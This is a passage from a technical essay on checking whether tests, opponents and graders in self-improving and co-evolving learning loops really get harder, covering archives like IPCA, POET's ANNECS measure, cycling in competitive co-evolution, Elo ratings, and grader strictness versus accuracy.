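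Measurement error can also make a harder test fail the rule that every agent must score lower on it. Suppose a new test lowers every agent's true pass rate from 50% to 45%, and both tests have 200 tasks. The standard error of the measured drop is also about five points, so each agent shows a drop about 84% of the time. If the errors are independent, five agents all show a drop 42% of the time, and ten agents all show one 18% of the time. A practical version of the rule would allow small gains, for example up to two standard errors.

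A test that nobody can pass satisfies this rule against every other test, so meeting it doesn't make a test useful.

### Keeping every old task

A designer can also guarantee how two tests rank in difficulty without running any agents. If the new test contains every task from the old one, and an agent must pass every task to pass a test, then any agent that passes the new test also passes the old one. The new test is therefore at least as hard for every agent, including agents that nobody has built yet.

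| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 (added) | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent 2 | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Agent 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Adding tasks to a test can make it easier unless scoring is all-or-nothing. Under average scoring, an agent that passes 5 of 10 tasks will pass 10 of 15 if the designer adds five easy ones, which raises its score from 50% to 67%. The testing conditions must also stay the same, since a longer time limit could let an agent pass old tasks that it used to fail.

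When agents' results vary from run to run, all-or-nothing scoring makes a test harder to pass as tasks are added, even if the new tasks are no harder than the old ones. An agent that passes each task 95% of the time, independently, will pass all the tasks in a 10-task test 60% of the time, in a 20-task test 36% of the time, and in a 100-task test 0.6% of the time. Long before the test reaches 100 tasks, nearly every agent will score zero, and the loop won't be able to use the scores to choose between them. A single faulty task that no agent can pass has the same effect on a test of any size.

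### Separating agents that tied

The best agents get nearly identical scores on a saturated test, so a designer might require the new test to give different scores to agents that scored about the same on the old one.

| | Old test | Test D | Test E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Agent 2 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Agent 3 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Agent 4 | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Test D separates the two strong agents and test E separates the two weak ones, so both meet the requirement. But test E is easier than the old test, because two agents do better on it and none does worse. Tied agents can also get different scores by luck, or because the new test measures an unrelated ability. Separation therefore shows that a test is informative, but doesn't show that it is harder.

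For a self-improving loop, how well a test tells systems apart may matter more than how hard it is. Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, evolved rules for deciding whether a row of nine binary cells contains more ones than zeros. They measured each rule's true quality by running it on all 512 possible rows. The search used 64 rows at a time, which evolved along with the rules. Of the four methods, the one that rewarded rows that many rules got wrong produced the weakest rules. The best method also rewarded rows for telling rules apart, with extra credit for differences that few other rows revealed. The evidence is limited to one small problem and ten runs per method. Each method also changed how the search scored the rules, so better rows may not explain the whole gain.

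### Which tasks a comparison needs

The idea of rewarding tasks for separating agents comes from *co-evolutionary computation*, which since about 1990 has studied how to evolve solutions together with the tasks that test them. One approach in this field treats each task as a separate objective instead of adding up results across tasks. Agent a *Pareto-dominates* agent b if a does at least as well as b on every task and better on at least one. The rule about a group of agents is the same relation with the roles of agents and tests swapped.

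In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), de Jong and Pollack worked out which tasks such a comparison needs. A task *distinguishes* agent a from agent b if a scores higher on it. A set of tasks is a *complete evaluation set* for a group of agents if, for every pair a and b in the group, whenever any possible task distinguishes a from b, some task in the set does too.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
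|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent 2 | fail | fail | pass |
| Agent 3 | pass | pass | fail |

Agent 3 dominates agent 1. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 dominates the other because, of the two, only agent 1 passes task 2 and only agent 2 passes task 3. If the designer removed task 2, agent 1 would fail every remaining task and agent 2 would appear to dominate it. A loop might then discard agent 1, even though it passes a task that agent 2 fails.

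De Jong and Pollack proved that a complete evaluation set ranks agents exactly as their underlying abilities would. The proof assumes that one agent exceeds another in some ability exactly when some possible task gives it a higher score. If a dominates b on a complete set, a scores at least as well on every task and higher on at least one. If b were better in some ability, some possible task would favour b, so the complete set would also contain a task that favours b, which contradicts a's dominance. So a is at least as good in every ability, and because a scores higher on some task, it is better in at least one. A similar argument proves the converse.

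The set needs at most one task for each ordered pair of agents, so 20 agents need no more than 20 × 19 = 380 tasks, even if millions of tasks exist. Finding these tasks is hard because a designer would have to search all possible tasks to be sure that none distinguishes a from b, and each new agent adds pairs to check. The assumption about abilities also fails if an agent can pass a task because it has seen the answer, or if the grader makes mistakes.

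A complete set doesn't have to be hard either. If two weak agents differ only on easy tasks, the set must include at least one of those tasks. So the best test for comparing all the agents in a loop's history may be easier than the best test for its current strongest agent.

### What counts as a solution

Even with the right tasks, a designer has to choose a *solution concept*, which defines what counts as a solution. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* (Popovici, 2017) gives the example of placing a limited number of safety valves in a network of water pipes. Each possible pattern of damage is a task, and the score is how much of the network still gets water. Suppose one placement scores 90, 90 and 30 on three patterns of damage, and another scores 60 on all three. The first has the better average, but the second has the better worst case. Under Pareto dominance,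 neither beats the other, so both belong to the solution. *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* points out that, under a similar concept, the solution to rock-paper-scissors is all three moves.

The choice of solution concept determines whether a search can be relied on to improve. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) imagined an algorithm that remembers everything it has ever found and periodically reports its best solution so far. He showed that some solution concepts guarantee that these reports get steadily better, but the one built into conventional co-evolutionary algorithms doesn't.

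An invented example shows how a decline can happen even with perfect memory. Of ten possible tasks, agent A passes six and agent B passes four. The algorithm discovers the tasks gradually and reports whichever agent passes more of the tasks discovered so far.

| Tasks found so far | A passes | B passes | Agent reported | Its total on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | A | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | B | 4 |
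| 10 | 6 | 4 | A | 6 |

The report gets worse at the second step, even though the algorithm has discarded nothing and its test still includes all the earlier tasks. The three new tasks happened to be ones that B can pass and A can't. A loop that chooses agents by their average score has the same weakness whenever its new tasks test one kind of ability more than others.

### Forgetting after tasks are retired

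Most loops also discard tasks, which creates another way for agents to regress. The Lean proof agent's system, for instance, retires tasks that every current agent solves. This saves computation and keeps the test informative, but later agents can lose the skills those tasks tested without lowering their scores.

Suppose a champion passes 6 of 10 tasks, and the designer replaces four of those six with harder tasks that the champion fails, so it now passes 2 of 10. A new agent passes 5 of the current 10 but none of the four retired tasks. The loop selects the new agent, although the champion passes 6 of all 14 tasks and the new agent passes 5.

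Discarding more selectively doesn't solve the problem. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (de Jong, 2004) considers a search that keeps only the agents and tasks that nothing else dominates. Suppose its agent solves task A but not task B, and the search drops A. A new agent that solves B but not A then appears to dominate the old agent and replaces it, so the search can no longer solve A.

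A more cautious search might keep several layers of agents, along with the tasks that separate them. The first layer holds the agents that no other agent dominates, the second holds those that would be undominated if the first layer were removed, and so on. De Jong showed that no fixed number of layers is enough. Once every agent in the archive passes a task, it no longer separates them, so the search drops it. New agents that can't pass the task may then replace, layer by layer, all the agents that could.

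A designer can still retire mastered tasks instead of running them every round, as long as the tasks stay in storage. Before accepting a new champion, the loop can test it on a random sample of the retired tasks. If the champion can no longer do 10% of the retired tasks, a sample of 30 will include at least one of those about 96% of the time. This check won't prevent all forgetting, but it will usually catch a large loss.

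### An archive that never goes backwards

De Jong's own algorithm, the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA), rules out this kind of loss. It keeps an archive of agents and an archive of tasks, and every result is a simple pass or fail. De Jong defines *monotonic progress* by two conditions that must hold between any time t and any later time t′:

1. If a single agent in the archive at time t passes every task in some set of archived tasks, then a single agent in the archive at t′ also passes every task in that set.
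2. Some agent in the archive at t′ passes every task in a set that no agent in the archive at t could pass in full.

The first condition rules out losses, and the second requires a gain. Both apply all-or-nothing scoring to every possible subset of the tasks, so agents with different strengths can each contribute.

Starting from two empty archives, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Remove every archived agent that another archived agent dominates.
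2. Generate new agents and new tasks.
3. Add the new tasks that are needed to show that a new agent can do something the archived agents can't. Also add a task if it defeats a new agent that passes every archived task.
4. Add each new agent unless an archived agent dominates it or has exactly the same results.
5. Never remove a task.

In the example below, the archive starts with agent A and tasks 1 and 2, then gains agent B and tasks 3 and 4.

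| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Agent B | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent C | fail | pass | fail | not tried |

A and B get the same results on tasks 1 and 2. B passes task 3 and A fails it, so task 3 enters the archive, followed by B. Both agents fail task 4, so it doesn't distinguish them and stays out, however hard it is. The next cycle removes A because B dominates it. Agent C then enters without a new task because it passes task 2, which B fails. The archive now contains B, which passes tasks 1 and 3, and C, which passes task 2.

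The first condition for monotonic progress holds because an agent leaves the archive only if another dominates it on all the archived tasks, so its replacement passes every task it passed. Tasks never leave the archive, so later agents face the same comparison. The second condition holds because no agent already in the archive passes every task that a newly admitted agent passes. If one did, it would either have the same results as the new agent or dominate it, and the algorithm would have rejected the new agent.

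IPCA's archived tasks also form a series of tests with monotonic hardness under all-or-nothing scoring, because each version contains the one before. The test therefore never gets easier in this sense, and the archive's agents don't lose abilities they had.

De Jong tested IPCA on an artificial problem in which each agent is a list of three numbers and the goal is to raise all three. Each task checks only one number, so a search that chooses tasks poorly can raise one number while the others fall. Random changes lowered the numbers more often than they raised them, and rounding hid small improvements. DELPHI, an earlier algorithm by de Jong and Pollack, made no progress because it replaced an agent only with one that dominated it. IPCA improved steadily over 10,000 generations, while the same search without the archive quickly got worse.

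### What the guarantee costs

The archive of tasks grew throughout that experiment because IPCA never removes any. If a loop added ten tasks per round, an agent in round 100 would have to attempt 1,000 tasks. This takes very little compute when each task compares two numbers, but a lot of compute when each task is an hour of software engineering.

The guarantee also assumes that an agent always gets the same result on the same task, but language-model agents do not. Suppose one agent passes each of 50 tasks 95% of the time and another passes each 85% of the time. If both attempt every task once, the better agent dominates only about 11% of the time, because it usually fails at least one task that the worse agent passes. An archive of such agents would fill up with inferior ones that look useful because of a lucky pass. Repeated attempts would help, but they would multiply the cost of testing,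 which is already growing.

Other archives make different guarantees. De Jong introduced MaxSolve in 2005 for searches for the agent with the highest expected score, and found it more efficient than IPCA on a test problem over a range of settings. But an agent may get a higher total by losing a rare ability and gaining several common ones. The guarantee also can't cover tasks that nobody has found. In the ten-task example, the number of known tasks that the reported agent passes rises from three to four to six, while its total over all ten tasks falls and then recovers.

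Nash Memory, which Ficici and Jordan Pollack introduced in 2003, is for games in which agents test one another. Its solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player may mix several strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time. The algorithm keeps the current mixture in one set and stores strategies that might be needed later in another. According to de Jong, the mixture improves monotonically if the second set can grow without limit, but not if the algorithm has to prune it. The mixture is often much smaller than the set of all undominated agents. However, a game can have many equilibria, and some include dominated strategies.

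None of these guarantees covers the speed of improvement. Yo and de Jong note that reaching a given quality could take infeasibly long. An archive can only select from what the search produces, so if the search stops finding better agents, improvement will stall without violating any guarantee.

### Tasks that only a later agent solves

The remaining rule uses the loop's history. A new task counts as harder if all the earlier agents fail it and a later agent solves it. An impossible task never qualifies, because no agent solves it. But the designer has to wait for a solution, so it is always uncertain whether the newest tasks qualify.

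| | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Round-1 agent | fail | fail |
| Round-5 agent | pass | fail |
| Round-10 agent, if it kept its old skills | pass | pass |
| Round-10 agent, if it lost them | fail | pass |

The new task meets the rule whether or not the round-10 agent kept its old skills. If it kept them, no agent does better on the new task than on the old one, so the new task is harder for this group. If it lost them, the round-5 agent passes only the old task and the round-10 agent passes only the new one, so the tasks are different but neither is harder. An extreme case is a task that requires a password, which the designer reveals in round 9. Every earlier agent fails the task and the round-10 agent solves it, but the task requires no more skill than before.

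*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) turns a version of this rule into a measure of progress. The system it describes is a later version of POET, which evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. The measure is the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. To count, an obstacle course must be neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every agent from the run so far, including archived ones. A walker must also eventually reach the finish line with a high enough score.

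Comparing each course with the archived agents prevents a course from counting if the system has only returned to an old kind it had stopped using, because an archived walker could solve that course easily.

In the original POET, the count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. That version could build courses only from stumps, gaps and rough ground, and it ran out of new combinations. Enhanced POET generates the ground with a small neural network that can produce almost any shape. Its count rose a little more slowly after 30,000 iterations but was still rising after 60,000.

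### Rising difficulty or only novelty?

ANNECS rises when the system keeps producing courses that its existing agents can't master and then solving them. This could happen even if all the courses were equally hard, as long as each required a different skill. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from one run on its first 80 solved courses. Agents generally did badly on courses created much later than their own, as one would expect if the courses were getting harder, but later agents also had limited success on earlier courses. The system had produced specialists, so many of its courses probably can't be ranked by difficulty for that group of agents.

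Enhanced POET also favours novelty when it selects new courses. It ranks all the agents by their scores on a course and treats the course as novel if the ranking differs from those on existing courses, whatever the course's difficulty. If a new course lowered every agent's score by 20 points but left them in the same order, it would be harder for every agent but would not count as novel, as long as the scores stayed within the limits that the system uses.

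An experiment that doesn't use the count gives better evidence that the courses got harder. Wang and colleagues chose an early, a middle and a late course from each of five runs, and trained new walkers on these 15 courses from scratch. They used two standard learning algorithms and gave each attempt as much computation as POET had used to reach and solve that course. The new walkers could solve the early courses but did far worse on the middle and late ones. Gradually raising the ground from flat to its full height during training did not close the gap. This experiment measures difficulty for a newly trained walker, so the result doesn't depend on what POET's agents had learned.

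Some of this result comes from how the courses were chosen. "Late" refers to when POET solved a course, not when POET created it, so courses that took long to solve were more likely to count as late. Even so, the late courses were clearly harder for learners starting from scratch, even though these learners probably had larger computing budgets on them, because POET's route to a late course was usually longer.

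ANNECS doesn't measure this increase. A hundred courses of equal difficulty add as much to the count as a hundred that get steadily harder. Rising difficulty can even slow the count's growth. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown after 30,000 iterations to harder courses taking longer to solve. The original POET's flat count reflects a lack of new kinds of course and doesn't show how hard the existing ones were.

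A stricter count could add a course only if one agent solves it and every course already counted, and the agents that did this for earlier courses all fail the new one. Each addition would then make the collection a strictly harder all-or-nothing test for those agents. Enhanced POET would probably get a low count, because its later walkers often failed earlier courses. A high count would show that single agents were learning to solve more and more courses without forgetting earlier ones, though the newest course might be no harder than the others on its own.

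## Checking for progress when the test is an opponent

Once POET has built an obstacle course, the course stays the same, so anyone can test a new walker on it. Predator and prey robots test each other, and a newer opponent may not be a harder test. It only has to beat the agents it currently meets, which it can do without being better than earlier opponents.

### Going round in circles

Suppose a loop starts with an agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each round produces an agent that beats the previous one. The final column gives the average score against an opponent that picks its moves at random, counting a draw as half a win.

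| Round | New agent always plays | Against the previous agent | Against the round-1 agent | Against random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | 50% |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | Wins | 50% |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses | 50% |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Draws | 50% |

Each new agent beats the previous one, so the loop records only wins, yet the round-4 agent is identical to the round-1 agent. An agent that chose each move at random a third of the time would be safer, since no opponent can beat it on average. The loop does not select for that strategy, because always playing scissors scores higher against an opponent that always plays paper.

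Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 players that could mix the three moves in any proportion. The players could have played the safe mixture, but the populations went through the full cycle about every 40 generations.

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) found a similar cycle in simulated robots. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but sensed the predator only within a few centimetres. Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close, and prey either hid near a wall or kept moving fast. Chasing usually beats hiding, fast movement beats chasing, waiting beats fast movement, and hiding beats waiting. In the best run, the prey took up fast movement in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 58 and again in generation 98.

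### Local, historical and global progress

*The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of progress. An agent makes *local progress* if it does better against its current opponents, *historical progress* if it does better against opponents from earlier in the run, and *global progress* if it does better against all possible opponents. Nobody can test an agent against every possible opponent, so experimenters estimate global progress by testing agents against opponents from outside the run.

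The rock-paper-scissors loop makes only local progress. A loop can also make historical progress without global progress. Suppose all the prey in one run happen to escape by turning left, and the predators get better at cutting them off on that side. The latest predator beats every prey in the run's history, but it may be no better than its ancestors against prey that turn right.

### Reading a win matrix

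To check for historical progress, a designer saves the best agent and the best opponent from each round and later runs them against one another. The two tables below give invented win rates for the agents. In the first, both sides improve steadily.

| | Round-1 opponent | Round-4 opponent | Round-7 opponent | Round-10 opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-1 agent | 50% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Round-4 agent | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
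| Round-7 agent | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Round-10 agent | 90% | 85% | 70% | 50% |

Each column has a single opponent, so numbers that rise down a column show that the agents improved. Each row has a single agent, and the numbers fall along every row, so each new opponent is a harder test than the last for all four agents.

In the second table, progress breaks down in round 10.

| | Round-1 opponent | Round-4 opponent | Round-7 opponent | Round-10 opponent |
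|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-1 agent | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Round-4 agent | 70% | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Round-7 agent | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Round-10 agent | 25% | 35% | 70% | 50% |

The loop would record 50% in every round in both cases. In the second table, the round-10 agent beats the round-7 opponent more often than the round-7 agent did, which is why the loop selected it. But it beats the round-1 opponent only 25% of the time, down from 85% for its predecessor. The round-1 agent would also do better against the newest opponent than against any of the other three, and better than the round-10 agent does.

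### Five checks and what they cost

The full matrix requires many contests in a long run, so researchers have developed several versions that need fewer. The contest counts below are for a run of 500 rounds and include each pairing once. If results vary, each pairing needs repeated contests.

| Check | Procedure | Pairings | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current individual against ancestral opponents | Run each round's best agent against the best opponent from that round and every earlier one | 125,250 | Historical progress |
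| Master tournament | Run each round's best agent against the best opponent from every round, past and future | 250,000 | Historical progress and some sign of global progress |
| Coarse-grained matrix | Run a master tournament with only every tenth round | 2,500 | The same, but only for long-term trends |
| Dominance tournament | Keep a list of agents, and add a new one only if it beats everyone on the list | At most 10,000 if the list reaches 20 | Whether the run still produces agents that beat all earlier list members |
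| Cross-play | Run saved agents against opponents from independent runs | 2,500 for 50 agents and 50 opponents | Global progress, as far as the outside opponents are varied |

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the first check in 1995, and researchers usually draw its results as a shaded triangle called a CIAO plot. Steady progress appears as smooth shading, and regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published plots, of which eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that both irregular cycling and random drift can produce the tartan pattern, so researchers may not be able to tell from the plot why a run failed to progress.

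Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament tests an agent against opponents from later in the run as well as past ones. The later opponents are a better test of general skill because the agent has never faced them, but they aren't fully independent of the agent, since they descend from opponents that adapted to its population.

The dominance tournament, introduced by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen in 2002, quickly reveals a rock-paper-scissors cycle. It keeps a list of agents, and a new agent joins only if it beats every agent already listed. If rock starts the list, paper joins it, but scissors loses to rock and stays off, so the list never grows beyond two. With two competing populations, a new agent has to beat every listed agent on the other side. The list leaves out most of the run, so it can't show which abilities the agents lost between additions.

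Miconi and Channon introduced the coarse-grained matrix in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. Their creatures, built from jointed blocks, competed to get closer to a cube. Two populations evolved for 500 generations, each against the other's current champion. In one run, a champion from around generation 110 could beat every champion sampled from the other population across the whole run, but a more specialised creature soon replaced it. The replacement scored better because it got slightly closer to the cube against the current opponent, but the other population soon evolved a way to beat it.

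They also describe breakdowns that start with the opponent. When a new opponent beats every agent in a population, the loop promotes the agent that loses by the smallest margin, and that agent may do poorly against all other opponents.

Cross-play between two of their runs changed the ranking of the populations. In one run, some champions of one population had beaten every opponent sampled from that run. A population in the other run had no champion with a perfect record, but after the early generations it did much better against the combined opponents. The first population's perfect records were apparently due more to weak opponents than to skill.

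### The hall of fame

Keeping old opponents in use can prevent cycles. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a *hall of fame*, which saves the best individual from every generation as an opponent for later ones. If the best strategy cycled through rock, paper and scissors, all three would stay in the hall of fame, so an agent that beat only the latest opponent would gain little.

Nolfi and Floreano tested this with two populations of 100 robots over 100 generations, repeating each experiment ten times. In the standard version, each robot faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations. In the hall-of-fame version, it faced ten drawn at random from all earlier generations. Average scores in the master tournament rose to near the maximum in the hall-of-fame version but did not rise in the standard version. When robots from the two versions competed, the hall-of-fame robots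 tended to win, though by less than expected from the tournament scores.

The result changed when the prey had a wide-angle camera. The standard version then also made historical progress. The hall of fame still had better master tournament scores, but the standard robots tended to do better in cross-play. The evidence is clearest for the predators, since both groups of prey escaped more easily from the hall-of-fame predators. For the prey it is mixed, because each group of predators had more trouble with the prey evolved by its own method. Results varied widely between runs, so this doesn't prove that the hall of fame is worse, but it does show that better master tournament scores don't guarantee better agents.

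Nolfi and Floreano suggest that the growing hall weakens the pressure to beat current opponents. By generation 100, ten opponents drawn at random include the latest champion only about 10% of the time. Simione and Nolfi add that agents may adapt too closely to the opponents in the archive. Large systems have still used the idea. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) recounts that when self-play in the video game StarCraft II led to forgetting, the system's developers had agents play against all earlier members of a league.

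In another experiment, Nolfi and Floreano took the best co-evolved robots and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. In most of their set-ups, the new opponents reached near-perfect scores, even against champions that had beaten many earlier opponents. The exception was a more complex arena with obstacles and light sensors, where the new predators caught the fixed prey less than 15% of the time in eight of ten attempts. By comparison, the best co-evolved predators caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in nine of the ten runs. Even in this arena, new prey learned to escape the fixed predators. An opponent can therefore be hard to beat for every agent in its own history but easy for an agent trained specifically against it.

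### Comparing algorithms by global progress

Simione and Nolfi later built an algorithm that selects directly for broader skill. It trains ten agents against ten of the 80 current opponents for 100 generations, then ranks the agents by their results against all 80. An agent that got better against its ten training opponents but worse against the other 70 tends to drop out. The other 70 therefore work like a held-out test, except that the algorithm also uses them to choose between agents.

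They ran this five times for 150,000 generations each, alongside a plain algorithm without the filter. With the filter, the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 and 0.25 against prey of their own generation, where 1 would mean an instant catch. To look for global progress, they tested earlier agents against opponents from the end of the same run. Measurable gains continued until about generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. The plain algorithm showed neither historical nor global progress, although its agents kept improving against their current opponents. Small gains are hard to detect with five runs, so the later generations may still have improved slightly.

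*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared the filtering algorithm, called Generalist, with three that use archives. Each method had ten runs and the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps. The champion predator of each run then faced all 40 champion prey, so all the predators had the same opponents, as did all the prey.

| Method | Training opponents | Predators' average score | Preys' average score |
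|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random past champions, as in a hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | A limited archive that drops weaker champions | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | Past champions of ten populations that share an archive | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Strong current opponents, with a check against the rest | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods made progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved in every phase. This is good evidence for Generalist in this arena, since 39 of each champion's 40 opponents came from other runs. But the opponents were the same kind of robot in the same simulator, and even good champions had odd weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth.

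### Core War and human-made opponents

Opponents that people wrote for their own purposes make a more independent test. Core War, a game from 1984, has a large supply of them. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share one simulated memory and try to crash each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and revise warriors. In each round, the method searches for a new warrior that does well against the unchanged champions of earlier rounds.

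They first trained a separate warrior against each of 294 human-made warriors. Together, these specialists beat or tied 283 of the 294, but each one beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Success against the training opponent was therefore weak evidence of success in general.

Next they ran the full system from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-made warriors. They call the share of human-made warriors that a champion beats or ties its *generality*. Average generality rose over the rounds, which is much better evidence of global progress than victories within a run. The language model might have seen some of the human-made warriors in its training data, but this can't have helped much at the start, because a warrior it wrote without any search beat only 1.7% of the human-made warriors.

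Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles, meaning sets of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Training against up to ten past champions instead of only the latest reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Generality rose with both training methods, so a run can contain cycles and still improve against outsiders. Even with a single training opponent, each search started from all the earlier champions, which may have helped preserve useful code.

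A follow-up, *DEI*, has several language models write warriors and exchange their best ones after each round. It reports that this produces more robust warriors than self-play with one model does. Because of the exchange, the models' populations are no longer independent, so contests between them can't serve as an outside test.

### What Elo ratings assume

Designers often summarise a win matrix by giving each agent a rating. Arpad Elo's system, proposed for chess in 1961, predicts agent A's average score against agent B from their ratings:

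expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A rating lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. This is the simple item response model with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

The formula assumes that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Real games are only partly transitive. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many rock-paper-scissors cycles in human games at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work that found the same pattern in many games, with the most cycles at medium skill and the fewest at high skill. A loop whose agents have medium skill may therefore be especially likely to cycle through strategies without making progress.

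Elo's formula also assumes that rating gaps add up. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, A should score 91% against C, a gap of 400 points. *On the Limitations of Elo* argues that real games are largely transitive but that the gaps don't add up this way. A might score only 80% against C, for example. The ratings would then put the three in the right order, but a 400-point gain would not always mean the same thing.

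### Ratings that rise in a closed population

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors agents each play their favourite move 81% of the time and split the rest equally between the other two. Each newcomer then scores about 76% against its predecessor. If the designer rates it only from those games, its rating is 200 points higher than its predecessor's. The round-4 agent is therefore rated 600 points above the round-1 agent, although both favour rock and play identically.

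Fitting the ratings to games between all the agents removes this error. With equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, all of them would get the same rating. But the formula would then predict a score of 50% for every game, when the true score is often 76% or 24%, so the designer still needs the win matrix to see the cycle.

A complete fit can still mislead if the whole population shares a weakness. In the earlier example of prey that always turn left, the predators' ratings would rise steadily and predict results within the run well. The predators would be improving against those prey, but the improvement might disappear against any others. Playing more games within the run would make the ratings more precise without correcting this problem.

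Like item response scales, ratings have no natural zero, so a designer also needs a fixed reference. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used MoHex, a program that plays the board game Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. With perfect play set to zero, an agent's rating shows how far it is from the best possible play. No agent can surpass this reference, but most games and tasks have no known perfect player.

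*ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains simulated badminton players, instead compares two separate branches of training on one scale by having both play a fixed pool of opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing. Players trained mainly against recent opponents seemed to stop improving earlier than those trained against a wider range. But the pool includes earlier versions from training, so beating it is evidence of historical progress. Measuring global progress requires reference opponents from elsewhere, such as people or systems from other runs or developers.

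An agent can also become too strong for outside opponents to measure its progress. An agent rated 800 points above its reference should score 99%, and one rated 1,000 points above should score 99.7%. Over 200 games, the difference is little more than one win. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that training against a much weaker opponent fails for a similar reason, because changes to the agent hardly affect its results. Core War's human-made programs have a similar limit. One of the best warriors beat or tied all but 49 of the 317, so a later warrior could reach a higher generality score only by beating or tying some of those 49.

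## When the grader changes: stricter, more accurate or only different

Nobody has to judge who won a game of Core War, because the simulated memory shows which program is still running. Scientific papers, written proofs and much software need a grader that can weigh quality. In some co-evolving systems, that grader is a language model that changes along with the agent. (The Lean proof agent's designers did the reverse and changed the theorems while keeping the proof checker.)

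If agents score lower under a new grader, the new grader may be better at spotting bad work, or it may just reject more work, both good and bad.

### One hundred labelled items

Suppose people have labelled 100 pieces of work, 50 good and 50 bad, and several graders accept or reject each piece. A grader's accuracy is the number of good pieces it accepts plus the number of bad pieces it rejects.

| Grader | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Accuracy | Share accepted |
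|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 75% | 55% |
| B | 28 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 74% | 32% |
| C | 48 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 93% | 53% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0% |

The strictest possible grader rejects everything and is useless. Grader B rejects 11 more bad items than A but also 12 more good ones, so it is much stricter but no more accurate. Grader C rejects more bad items than A and fewer good ones, so it is far more accurate while accepting almost as many items.

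The effect on an agent's score depends on how much of its work is good. If a share g is good, and each grader treats the agent's work as it treated the labelled items, the acceptance rates are

A: 0.30 + 0.50g,  B: 0.08 + 0.48g,  C: 0.10 + 0.86g.

Switching from A to B lowers every agent's score by 22 to 24 points. By the rule that a test is harder if no agent does better on it, B is harder than A, and a grader that rejects everything is harder still. Switching from A to C lowers the score of any agent whose work is less than about 56% good and raises the score of any better agent, so neither grader is harder for all agents.

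A self-improving loop depends more on the number that multiplies g, which is the grader's *acceptance gap*: its acceptance rate for good work minus its acceptance rate for bad work. When an agent's share of good work rises by 10 points, its score rises by 8.6 points under C, 5 under A, 4.8 under B, and not at all under a grader that rejects everything. Real improvements would therefore be easier to distinguish from noise if C replaced A, but not if B did.

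A grader can also change without becoming stricter or more accurate. Another grader could accept 40 good items and 15 bad ones, as A does, yet disagree with A on up to 50 of the 100 items. Switching to it could change which agents the search keeps without changing either summary figure.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a grader

Iacob and colleagues published the Red Queen Gödel Machine in June 2026 and reported new experiments in an October revision. They wrote that "the bar keeps rising". Each entry in the system's archive is a workspace containing the task agents, the graders, and a meta-agent that edits all of their code. The same search therefore produces both the agents and their graders.

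The search runs in stages called *epochs*. During an epoch, one frozen grader marks all the work that needs judgement. Meanwhile the search produces new graders and tests them on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, the best new grader takes over if it beats the current one.

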